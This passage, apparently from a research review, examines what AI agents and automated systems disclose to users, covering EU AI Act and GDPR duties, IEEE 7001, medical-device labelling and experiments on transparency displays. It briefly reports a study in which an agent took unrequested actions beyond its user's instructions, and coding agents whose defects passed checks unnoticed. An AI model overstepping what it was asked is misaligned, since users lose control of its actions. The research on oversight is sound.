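The study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that people who see fewer requests read each one more carefully. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. Another first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

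The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. Users in this group personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The two designs differed in several ways, so the smaller number of prompts may not have caused the difference in blocking, but it clearly wasn't enough to make people careful.

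### What selection can hide

Whoever decides what the user sees can leave out what matters. The bare prompt about the auditor's file could be entirely accurate, and the user would still approve a transfer she had forbidden. An omission may also benefit the company. Fallon and Blaha's rule lets a music recommender say little, because one bad song does the listener almost no harm. But if record labels pay to have their songs recommended, the listener may never find out why her playlists have changed. The rule would have required Boeing to tell pilots about MCAS, since an MCAS error could be fatal, but only if the people applying the rule had recognised the danger.

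Letting users tap to see the details doesn't solve this, because they have to suspect a problem before they look. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a check fail, and sometimes had a defect that passed the checks. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed. When the checks passed, they often missed the defects while feeling highly confident, and some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the problem. Details shown only on request will mostly help users who already know that something has gone wrong.

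*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, on the grounds that a reviewer who has stopped asking has probably stopped reviewing. A hospital, for example, could check whether its clinicians ever open the details for dangerous drugs. It would have to interpret the result carefully, since an expert may have good reason not to look.

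The overview needs checking too, particularly if the agent writes it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) points out that research on how people read agents' summaries does not settle what those summaries contain. Hossain and colleagues take the facts from a separate record of the agent's actions, rather than from the agent's own account, and link each statement to the events behind it. Their participants still had to trust that the program had picked the right events, which it always had in the study.

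Some facts are important enough that an agent should disclose them without relying on its own judgement or waiting for the user to ask. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a permission request should show whether the user can undo the action, with a stronger warning or a second confirmation if she can't. A request to delete the only copy of a folder would then look different from a request to delete a file with a backup, however many requests she had already approved. In their survey, 57.9% of respondents also wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. Few people will read such a record before they click "allow", but they can use it afterwards to find out what they agreed to.

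## What laws and standards require

Regulators mostly place the duty to disclose on the company that sells an agent or the organisation that uses it. They often require the information in writing and before anyone switches the agent on.

An authority can check a written disclosure against test results and fine a company for false statements. The disclosure also doesn't depend on the agent's account of itself, which may be incomplete or wrong. But the company writes it months before the user needs it, so it can't cover current conditions. For example, a drone's instructions can include a warning that its camera works badly in fog, but they can't alert the user to fog at the harbour this afternoon.

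### Providers, deployers and users in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. If a software company sells a bank a program that scores loan applications, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The loan officer who reads the score is the user in the ordinary sense, and the Act calls the applicant an affected person.

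Article 13 governs what the software company owes the bank. It applies only to high-risk systems, which the Act identifies in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and Annex I lists laws on products, such as medical devices and toys, whose safety may depend on AI. The provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use, and the European Commission's *Article 13* page sets out what they must contain:

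- the system's intended purpose
- the level of accuracy found in testing, with the measures used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it
- known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse
- when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people
- where applicable, information that helps the deployer explain and interpret the output

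These instructions are much more useful than an overall claim of "95% accurate". For example, the software company might have to write that its scores are less accurate for applicants who moved to the country within the last year. A loan officer who knows this can trust the program with most applications and check recent arrivals' applications more carefully. However, the phrases "when appropriate" and "where applicable" are open to interpretation, and the provider interprets them first.

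The instructions also go to the bank, which may file them without showing them to the loan officer. According to the recital that explains the article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, they should help deployers understand how a system works and what its strengths and limitations are. A separate article requires the bank to choose trained and competent people to oversee the program, so the loan officer will probably learn about its limits in training, if at all. People who use an agent privately at home aren't deployers under the Act, and Article 13 wasn't written for them.

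Article 50 covers far more systems but requires much less. Its first paragraph requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, this information must be clear and provided no later than the first interaction. In its answers to common questions, the Commission lists AI agents, chatbots and avatars as examples of such systems.

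The provider can omit the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are interacting with an AI system. According to the law firm William Fry, this exception is narrow under the Commission's guidelines. Another law firm, CMS, suggests a notice such as "You are interacting with an AI system" for a customer-service chatbot. Companies that break the rule risk a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

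Such a notice identifies the program as an AI but doesn't include its purpose or how often it is wrong. The flight-booking program that recommends a more expensive flight for a 15-euro commission has to identify itself as an AI. But booking flights is not on the high-risk list, and the AI Act doesn't require the program to mention the commission. EU consumer law comes closer to requiring this, since it bans traders from showing search results without disclosing payments for a higher ranking. It is less clear whether that ban covers a program that gives a single recommendation and favours a flight simply because it pays a higher commission.

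Many of the machines in transparency research fall outside these articles. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, which would include the robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. It also doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so MCAS would not have counted as AI, and aircraft have their own safety law anyway. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, moved machinery to its own law too. The Commission must add comparable requirements for AI to the machinery rules, which should apply by August 2028.

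### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

A loan applicant never uses the bank's scoring program, but its output may determine whether she can buy a flat. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives her the right to ask the bank for an explanation if it bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

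The right applies even if the loan officer made the final choice, as long as she relied on the score. It doesn't cover decisions based on systems used as safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, as the law firm Steptoe points out. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision. That is a sensible test, because an applicant who is told "Your score was 412 and we require 450" learns a main element of the decision but can't tell whether the bank has made a mistake.

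Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, describes it as being in the shadow of an older right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. When a solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, she can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and for the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process her data, must provide this information.

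For years, lawyers disagreed about how much a controller had to reveal. The EU Court of Justice ruled on the question on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a 10-euro-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the assessment, cited trade secrecy and resisted explaining it in detail. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information the firm did give her indicated that her creditworthiness was good.

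The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that a controller could say how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that she would have passed if her monthly income had been 1,900 euros instead of 1,600. An applicant who really earns 1,900 could then see that the lender has the wrong figure and ask for a correction.

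A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. National law can't simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access.

The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, not merely a plausible justification. But the suggested method lets companies choose which factors to mention. Several changes might each have reversed the decision, and a lender could truthfully mention income but omit the applicant's postcode, which she might most want to challenge. She also gets the explanation after the decision, and usually has to ask for it.

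### Which duties apply now

The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. The table shows who owes each duty and whether it applies as of October 2026.

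| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | Does it apply now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use (AI Act, Article 13) | Provider | Deployer | No |
| Notice of dealing with an AI (AI Act, Article 50) | Provider | The person dealing with it | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Explanation of a decision (AI Act, Article 86) | Deployer | Affected person | Formally yes, but without effect |
| Information about the logic (GDPR) | Controller | The person whose data it processed | Yes, since 2018 |

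Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, so it took effect with most of the Act in August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed, and without them there are no high-risk decisions to explain. In a presentation on its proposal, circulated as the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission said that Article 86 might already apply but would not yet have practical effect, because no entities were subject to it. For now, the loan applicant has to rely on the GDPR.

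A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. In 2029, for example, a bank could buy a credit-scoring program that lacks the instructions required by Article 13. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

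The GDPR may change too. The Commission proposed amendments to it in the same package as the Omnibus. These were still under negotiation when the Omnibus became law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### IEEE 7001 and its levels

The AI Act specifies what a provider must disclose but not how users should be able to access it. IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), is more specific about access. It covers autonomous systems of all kinds, from robots to medical diagnosis programs. It defines transparency as information from the system or its designers, so a printed manual can count as well as a spoken answer.

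The standard distinguishes five groups of people: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. Each group has its own scale, from level 0 (no transparency) to level 5, so a robot can score 4 for investigators and 1 for its user. The levels for investigators concern what the system records, because someone examining a crash needs a reliable log more than an easily understood display.

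Alan Winfield and other members of the working group described the levels for users in a 2021 paper, while the standard was still a draft. The table gives imagined examples of these levels for the care robot that phones an elderly man's daughter after he falls.

| Level | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual or similar, with general principles and example situations | The manual describes what the robot does after a fall |
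| 2 | Interactive training | He rehearses a fall in a simulation |
| 3 | On request, a brief and immediate explanation of the latest action | "I phoned your daughter because you fell and did not answer me" |
| 4 | On request, an account of what the system would do in a given situation | "If you fell, I would phone her, even at work" |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs | The robot reports what it is doing as it goes, more briefly once he is used to it |

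To reach level 3, the manufacturer has to give the user a way to ask the robot why it acted, such as a button or a spoken command, and the robot has to respond at once. A page on the company's website would not meet this requirement. An assessor can test this by letting the robot act, asking for the reason, and checking whether the robot gives one, but it is harder to test whether that reason is the true one.

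Level 4 would probably have been more useful to this man because he could have learned the robot's priorities before the call rather than after it. Those priorities are a large part of Lyons's intentional model.

A higher level isn't always better for the user, because the continuous explanations at level 5 have the same drawbacks as other adaptive displays. The standard leaves the designers of each product to choose a level for each group according to the risks. It also covers behaviour much more thoroughly than performance, so a robot could reach level 5 for users without ever telling them that it misses one fall in ten.

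### Performance figures for medical devices

Medical regulators are much more demanding about performance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a binding rule for medical image analysers, which mark suspicious areas on scans. The label must summarise the performance tests, including their methods, data and results, and break the results down by relevant factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. It must also warn when the device may perform worse than expected, such as on poor images or for certain groups of patients.

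In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the United Kingdom's medicines regulator published broader, non-binding principles called *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. They cover a device's intended use, performance, known biases and ways of failing, and, when available, its logic. They also cover timing, which written rules rarely do, and say manufacturers should consider telling users about an update when it happens and presenting some information at the stage of the work where users need it. In January 2025, the FDA followed with a draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which proposed what their labels should contain and gave a model card as one possible format.

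A label needs more than one number because a program's accuracy can differ between patients who have a disease and those who do not. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting them. In the study behind the decision, it correctly identified 87.4% of patients who had more than mild disease and 89.5% of those who did not.

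Suppose two clinics use the same program, and each tests 1,000 patients. In the first clinic, 200 patients have the disease. The program flags about 175 of them and 84 of the 800 healthy patients, so about 68% of those it flags are ill. In the second clinic, only 50 patients have the disease. The program flags about 44 of them and 100 healthy patients, so only about 30% of those it flags are ill. A nurse in the second clinic who tells every flagged patient that they are probably ill will usually be wrong.

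The right figure differs from clinic to clinic, so the manufacturer can't print one that suits them all. It can print the two rates and describe the patients in its study, and each clinic can then work out what a positive result means for its own patients. This duty works best when both parties share it. Similarly, Article 13 would require the provider to state the accuracy it found in testing, but the bank knows more about its applicants.

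### What developers of language-model agents disclose

Developers of language-model agents reveal much less about performance. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They collected public information on each agent under 45 headings and gave the companies four weeks to correct it. Only four of the 30 agents' developers sent substantive comments.

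The agent counts below are based on what developers have documented publicly. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so some may do more than their documentation says.

| What Staufer and colleagues found | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| Detailed record of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without a detailed record | 6 |
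| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |

More than half of the agents (16) show users some of what they are doing or why, although no law requires this of most of them. Fewer than a third come with published capability results. Developers have a practical reason for this difference. A visible record helps users correct the agent and see that it hasn't frozen, while a published error rate mainly discourages them from buying it. But a visible record can't replace an error rate, because a user who watches an agent fill in a form step by step may still not know how often it gets such forms wrong.

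Even the nine sets of benchmark results are a rough guide. A benchmark measures success on a fixed list of tasks, which may be quite unlike what the user has in mind. Developers also tend to evaluate the underlying model and not the finished agent, with its tools and its memory. Staufer and colleagues found only four agents with their own system cards, documents that report on risks and tests: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (In their case study of ChatGPT Agent, they count only two.)

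Disclosure is especially limited for some agents that work with little supervision. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, gives users no easy way to steer it during a task. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluations, third-party tests or benchmark results for Comet. Under Fallon and Blaha's rule for selective disclosure, an agent that can spend a user's money or send messages on the user's behalf should disclose more than most agents.

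The information was current at the end of 2025, seven months before Article 50 began to apply, so the figure of 21 agents describes practice before the duty took effect. Some of those companies may have added a notice since. The earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found ample information about capabilities and little about safety, but it chose agents by different criteria, so the counts can't show a trend.

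Business platforms generally leave it to the customer who builds an agent to tell people that the agent is an AI. The AI Act puts that duty on the provider, but a shop that builds a chatbot on another company's platform and offers it under its own name may itself be the provider, and it can easily add a notice.

Article 13 would be much harder for a company to comply with. Suppose the company uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants. Because this puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, the company takes on the provider's duties. From December 2027, it may have to state how accurate the agent is, although it can't inspect the model and has never tested it on applicants. Staufer and colleagues describe agents like this as joint products of a platform and a business, neither of which can see all of the other's contribution. The company will need test results from the platform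 or the skill to run its own tests, and many companies have neither.

### What the agent is for and what it is doing now

Most of these rules suit a program that produces one output and stops. The loan program gives a score, the officer interprets it, and the applicant can ask for the reasons later. An agent that works for an hour is different because its user may need to step in halfway.

Under rules like Article 13, the operator of the hovering rescue robot would learn what the robot is for and in which conditions its sensors work badly, but her screen wouldn't have to show which step the robot is on.

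Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, comes closest to requiring agents to tell users about their goals and performance. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to monitor its operation, notice anomalies and stop it. Article 12 also requires automatic logs. A provider could reasonably meet these duties by displaying the current goal, but it might instead rely on an alarm, a stop button and a log that someone reads later. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and only from the postponed dates.

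Users can't get live information, such as the agent's current goal, from any other source in time, whereas they could look up its purpose or, in principle, its test results. But a legal requirement to provide live information would be hard to enforce, which is a reasonable argument for leaving it out of the law. An authority can compare a stated accuracy with a test, but to check a message about the agent's current goal, it would have to reconstruct what the agent was doing at that moment. A company could also technically comply by showing a message that is often wrong. IEEE 7001 shows that a standard can at least require the function to exist and let an assessor try it out.

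The table compares the duties with the information users might need. "Current goal" includes what the agent is doing at the moment.

| Rule or standard | Purpose | Current goal | Performance | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Yes | No | Yes, with known limits and risks | Partly, to help interpret outputs |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | Partly, through the ability to monitor | Partly, through awareness of limits and anomalies | Partly, to help interpret outputs |
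| AI Act, Article 50 (notice of AI) | No | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Partly, the system's role in the decision | No | No | Yes, after the decision |
| GDPR, as read in C-203/22 | Partly, the significance of the processing | No | No | Yes, usually on request |
| IEEE 7001, levels for users | Partly, from level 1 | Yes at level 5 | No | Yes, from level 3 |
| FDA rule for image analysers | Yes | No | Yes, with a breakdown of results | No |
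| Medical-device transparency principles (not binding) | Yes | No | Yes | When available |

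## Whether more disclosure improves people's use of automation

A company can follow every disclosure rule without helping its users get better at deciding when to rely on an agent. Experiments can test whether the disclosed information helps, and the views about what users should know predict different results.

If users need an agent's reasons and forecasts, people who see them should reject more wrong advice. Accepting more right advice is not enough, because a display could cause that just by making people more agreeable. If users need the agent's current goal and performance, supervisors who see them should notice faults sooner and intervene at better moments. If users need to know the agent's purpose, people who are told it should predict unfamiliar behaviour better. The case for selective disclosure requires much weaker evidence, only that some of the information makes no difference.

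### Choosing between an agent's plans

An experiment published by Mercado and colleagues in 2016 provides the clearest evidence that people use an agent's advice better when it discloses more. Participants directed uncrewed vehicles on land, at sea and in the air to defend a base. For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. Participants had to weigh the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and received four intelligence messages, only two of which mattered.

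The basic display gave only the plans. A fuller one added the agent's reasons, in a text box and in a wheel whose wedges showed how much each factor counted. The fullest also showed what the agent was unsure of, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The table uses the acceptance and rejection rates that Bhaskara reports. Sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) were calculated for this report from those group averages, so they only approximate participants' individual scores.

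| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 0.83 | −0.29 |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 1.57 | −0.34 |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.10 | −0.17 |

Giving reasons improved participants' acceptance of right advice and their rejection of wrong advice by about the same amount. Adding information about uncertainty raised the rejection of wrong advice by 14 points but changed the acceptance of right advice by only two points, which was not significant. These results support giving users reasons and forecasts, because sensitivity rose at each step while bias changed little, meaning participants became better at telling good advice from bad rather than just more willing to agree.

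If the agent were right 80 times in 100, showing users its uncertainty as well as its reasons, rather than its reasons alone, would lead to about four more correct decisions per 100, roughly three of them from catching wrong advice. Participants didn't take longer to decide or report a higher workload with the fuller displays.

However, Mercado and colleagues made the task easier by having the agent always give accurate supporting information, even though its recommendations were sometimes wrong. Participants could therefore rely on the displayed information to check the advice. Users lose that check if an agent's stated reasons are as unreliable as its recommendations, and we can't tell from this experiment how much of the benefit would remain.

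In other experiments on choosing plans, people also made more correct choices when displays showed more information. The review of 17 studies by van de Merwe and colleagues describes a similar base-defence experiment with this result. In another experiment with the same result, an agent called the Recommender proposed vehicles for a search, and participants checked its proposals against travel time, search time and fuel use. The later experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues fits this pattern.

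### When extra information undoes the gain

In Wright and colleagues' convoy experiment, participants accepted wrong advice less often when they were given the reason for it. Adding the age of a fog report undid this benefit. Neither addition affected how often participants rejected correct advice.

A designer who relied on participants' ratings would have rejected the display that gave only the reason, even though it had the fewest wrong acceptances. According to Bhaskara, participants trusted this display least and the fullest display most. The pattern in the trust scores was weak (p = 0.046), but participants also rated the reason-only display as significantly less usable than either of the others.

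Forecasts had mixed results too. In an earlier experiment, Wright and colleagues had participants guide a team of soldiers and a robot between checkpoints, choosing among three routes to save fuel and battery power. People who saw the reasons behind the route information used less fuel than people who saw only coloured routes. Adding a bar graph of how each choice would affect the total increased fuel use, though it stayed lower than with the coloured routes alone. Battery use didn't show the same pattern. When Wright and colleagues ran the task without the robot, the displays made no difference.

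Selkowitz and colleagues found a benefit from showing forecasts, but participants in their study made no decisions. They watched a simulated robot accompany a squad, and the researchers occasionally paused the simulation to ask questions. People who saw the robot's predicted outcomes gave the best answers about its reasons and about what would happen next. When the display also showed uncertainty, people no longer did significantly better than those with simpler displays.

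Showing uncertainty helped in the base-defence task but not here, perhaps because Mercado's participants could act on it. If they learned that fog might slow the vehicle in Plan A, they could look harder at Plan B. Selkowitz's participants had no Plan B, so a second, half-transparent block beside an icon only gave them something else to interpret. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this is a guess, but researchers could test it by giving people the same uncertain forecast with and without a choice to make.

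These results also help to explain how disclosure can look both harmless and harmful. Van de Merwe and colleagues found no study in which more disclosure made decisions less accurate. But Wright's fullest display lost a gain that a simpler display had achieved, so it was a mistake even if it was no worse than the barest one. Comparing only the fullest and barest displays would miss this loss.

The fear that disclosure overloads users has less support. Only two of the 17 studies found a higher mental workload with more disclosure. One measured workload by how long people's eyes rested on the display, which indicates reading but not necessarily strain. In the other, the increase came mainly from a question about physical effort, and the researchers suspected that participants had answered it with the amount of text in mind.

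### Supervising an agent at work

An operator supervising a working agent has to notice when something is going wrong, often while doing another job. Studies of this task used more experienced participants, and their results are less favourable to disclosure.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. In the first two, the automation controlled individual components, for example by regulating a valve or shutting off a pump. The transparent displays showed this activity beside the components. Separate screens let crews follow controllers and programs in detail, and spoken messages told them what the automation was doing.

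As van de Merwe and colleagues describe the results, this helped crews respond faster to faults, detect more deviations in the plant, achieve more of their goals and find the task less complex. Crews also reported better awareness of the situation when a spoken message gave the cause of a failure as well as the equipment that had failed. That is some support for giving reasons, although the questionnaire may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

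In the third experiment, an agent took over whole procedures and started up the plant from cold. Separate displays showed which part of the sequence it was performing, what it would do next, what it had already done, and any alerts. These displays come close to what Lyons asks for in his task model, so the experiment is a good test of whether operators benefit from seeing an agent's goal and progress.

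Crews with the displays achieved no more of their goals and reported no better awareness than crews who had to work out the agent's activity from the state of the plant. They also detected fewer deviations and made fewer checks. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that crews struggled to monitor the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate screens drew their attention away from the plant.

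Skraaning and Jamieson warn designers not to assume that what works for components will work for agents. The warning is sensible, but the automation became more independent at the same time as the information about it moved to separate screens. If the separate screens caused the problem, designers could solve it by showing the agent's current step next to the pumps and valves it is operating. These three experiments cannot show whether that would be enough.

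Better evidence for the task model comes from experiments with several drones, which van de Merwe and colleagues also cover. Participants looked for objects on the ground and steered the drones away from hazards. In some cases a drone displayed what it could and couldn't do, with messages such as "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path". Participants then had better awareness and a lower workload, and there were signs that they avoided hazards faster and found more objects.

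That message is useful because it also tells the operator which part of the job is now hers. The start-up displays in the nuclear simulator described the agent's work in detail, but apart from the alerts, they included little that helped crews decide what to do next. Similarly, a rescue robot's operator may learn about its progress from "Searching, step 4 of 7", but "I can't search under the trees" gives her a reason to send someone.

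Experienced navigators also understood an agent better when it disclosed more, but they took longer. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of a system that steers ships to avoid collisions and groundings. The study used 16 traffic situations, half of them complex, and four displays that showed different combinations of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. More disclosure improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. They normally understood less of the system's reasoning in complex traffic, but this difference disappeared with the fuller displays.

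But when the display included the reasoning, the navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned to do. A ship at 20 knots travels about 50 metres in five seconds, which hardly matters in the open sea but may matter a lot in a narrow channel. The navigators only had to interpret the display, so the experiment didn't show whether they would have taken over at the right time or left the system alone when it was right.

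### The US Army's experiment with pilots

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues are the most sceptical about disclosure. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* recommends that Army cockpits hide the workings of adaptive automation by default and show them mainly in training or on request. The 24 participants were qualified Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flying hours, so they can't be dismissed as novices.

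Each aviator did four tasks at once on a computer: watching warning lights, following radio instructions, keeping a moving circle on target, and balancing fuel between tanks. A program estimated the workload from the combination of tasks on the screen. When the estimate passed a threshold, the program took over one of the tasks or suggested that the aviator hand it over.

Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions. In two, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds and let the aviator adjust some of the program's rules, while in the other two the aviator had only a set of switches. Vogl and colleagues also varied who made the final decision. In one session of each kind, the program took and returned jobs by itself, and in the other, the aviator could decline these transfers.

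Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload and reduced awareness. A combined test of ten workload measures found a significant difference between sessions with and without the panel (p = 0.002), but only the individual measures can show which sessions were better. The table averages the figures Vogl and colleagues published for each kind of session.

| Measure | Panel hidden | Panel visible | Better result |
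|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | No reliable difference |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | Visible |
| Warning-light score | 65.2 | 67.5 | Visible |
| Understanding of the situation (0–1) | 0.78 | 0.70 | Hidden |
| Prediction of what comes next (0–1) | 0.29 | 0.63 | Visible |

These averages mostly contradict the conclusion. With the panel visible, pilots multitasked better, responded better to the warning lights and were much better at predicting what would happen next. Only their understanding of the situation was worse. Vogl and colleagues had reversed the signs of the multitasking and warning-light scores so that higher numbers meant a heavier workload (the table changes them back). They may have later misread the reversed scores, but that wouldn't explain the prediction scores, which they hadn't reversed. Alternatively, the published averages may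 be under the wrong headings. Until somebody resolves the discrepancy, the experiment is poor evidence for hiding information from pilots.

The results on who decides are more consistent. Understanding averaged about 0.84 when aviators could decline a change and about 0.64 when the program imposed it. Perhaps aviators are more likely to remember a change they have to approve. The panel had no reliable effect on trust. The experiment didn't count how often aviators accepted good suggestions and declined bad ones, so it can't show whether the panel or the option to decline helped them rely on the program when they should.

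### Sharing the agent's goal

Most of these displays mix the agent's goal with other information. Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, came closer to isolating the goal. They had 60 people aged 20 to 35 play a cooperative cooking game with a program. In each 50-second round, the person and the program shared a kitchen, put onions and tomatoes in a pot, and served as many of the ordered dishes as they could. Each person played 50 rounds after some practice.

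Half of the participants could see the program's intentions. The design followed a theory that divides intentions into three levels. In the game, these might be finishing a soup, fetching an onion for it, and moving left towards the onions.

People who saw the program's intentions trusted it more (p = 0.028) and felt that it contributed more to the team (p = 0.019), but their teams didn't score significantly higher (p = 0.37). These people pressed fewer keys but performed about as many useful actions, so they may have wasted less movement.

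Le Guillou and colleagues interpret the higher ratings of the program's contribution as a willingness to delegate control to it, but nobody in the game formally handed over control. The intentions also affected the program's perceived contribution more than its actual contribution. Relying on the program was probably a poor strategy, because teams tended to score lower when it did more of the work.

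The extra trust may be justified in at least one respect, because a cook is easier to work around when its next move is visible. But the experiment had only one program, so it couldn't test what Lee and See call resolution, which is how well people's trust distinguishes between more and less capable automation. Researchers could test this by pairing people with both a competent and a clumsy program and checking whether sharing intentions makes people trust the clumsy one less. If trust rose equally for both, the display would increase trust without helping people decide when to rely on the program.

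Another experiment tested whether people understand a robot better when they can see what drives it. In *What Does the Robot Think?*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016) showed 45 people a five-minute video of a small robot in a pen with a researcher. The robot had six drives ranked by priority, including sleeping to save its battery, protecting its motors, looking for humans, avoiding obstacles and roaming. Twenty-two participants saw only the video, and 23 also saw a diagram in which each drive lit up as it took control.

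Wortham and colleagues then asked what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing, and marked the answers out of 6. The average was 1.86 without the diagram and 3.39 with it (p = 0.0065). People's opinions of their own understanding were a poor measure of this improvement, since 68% of one group and 74% of the other thought they understood the robot's objective.

Even a live, accurate display can need explaining. Some participants with science or engineering degrees saw the diagram and still badly misunderstood what the robot was doing. One thought it was making a three-dimensional map, and another thought it was aiming for a black spot in a picture. The sleep drive lit up whenever the robot stood still with its lights off, but only one person noticed the connection.

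The diagram also made people more likely to believe the robot was "thinking" (65% versus 36%, p = 0.050), although they didn't rate it as more intelligent. Wortham and colleagues had expected the opposite, since people who can see a mechanism might be less likely to describe it in human terms. They suggest viewers were surprised by how many separate behaviours a robot needs just to get around a room.

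"Thinking" is a loose word, and a viewer who uses it for switching between six priorities hasn't necessarily misunderstood the robot. This side effect would be harmful if she then expected the robot to notice things it can't, such as that a child is frightened of it. The experiment didn't measure whether viewers formed such expectations, and none of them had to rely on the robot. It therefore supports the claim that disclosing purpose and goals helps people understand the machine, but not the further claim that it helps them use it better.

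### Why the reviews disagree

Van de Merwe and colleagues see an overall trend towards a benefit from transparency. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi statistically combined the results of ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average, though the two findings can both be right.

One reason is that counting results can give a different impression from averaging them. Suppose that in ten hypothetical studies, transparency changes performance by 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.9 standard deviations. A reviewer who counts will find three clear improvements, six studies with little or no effect, and one clear decline, which looks like a favourable trend. The average is only 0.11, with a 95% interval from about −0.25 to 0.47 if each study counts equally. A reviewer who averages therefore can't conclude that transparency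 helps, but she can't conclude that it doesn't help either, because the interval includes a little harm, no effect and a useful benefit.

Van de Merwe and colleagues relied on counting because some of their 17 studies reported full statistics and others almost none, which prevented a more rigorous comparison. Counting has another weakness when each study measures several things. If a researcher runs five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold and transparency has no effect, there is still about a 23% chance that at least one test will appear significant.

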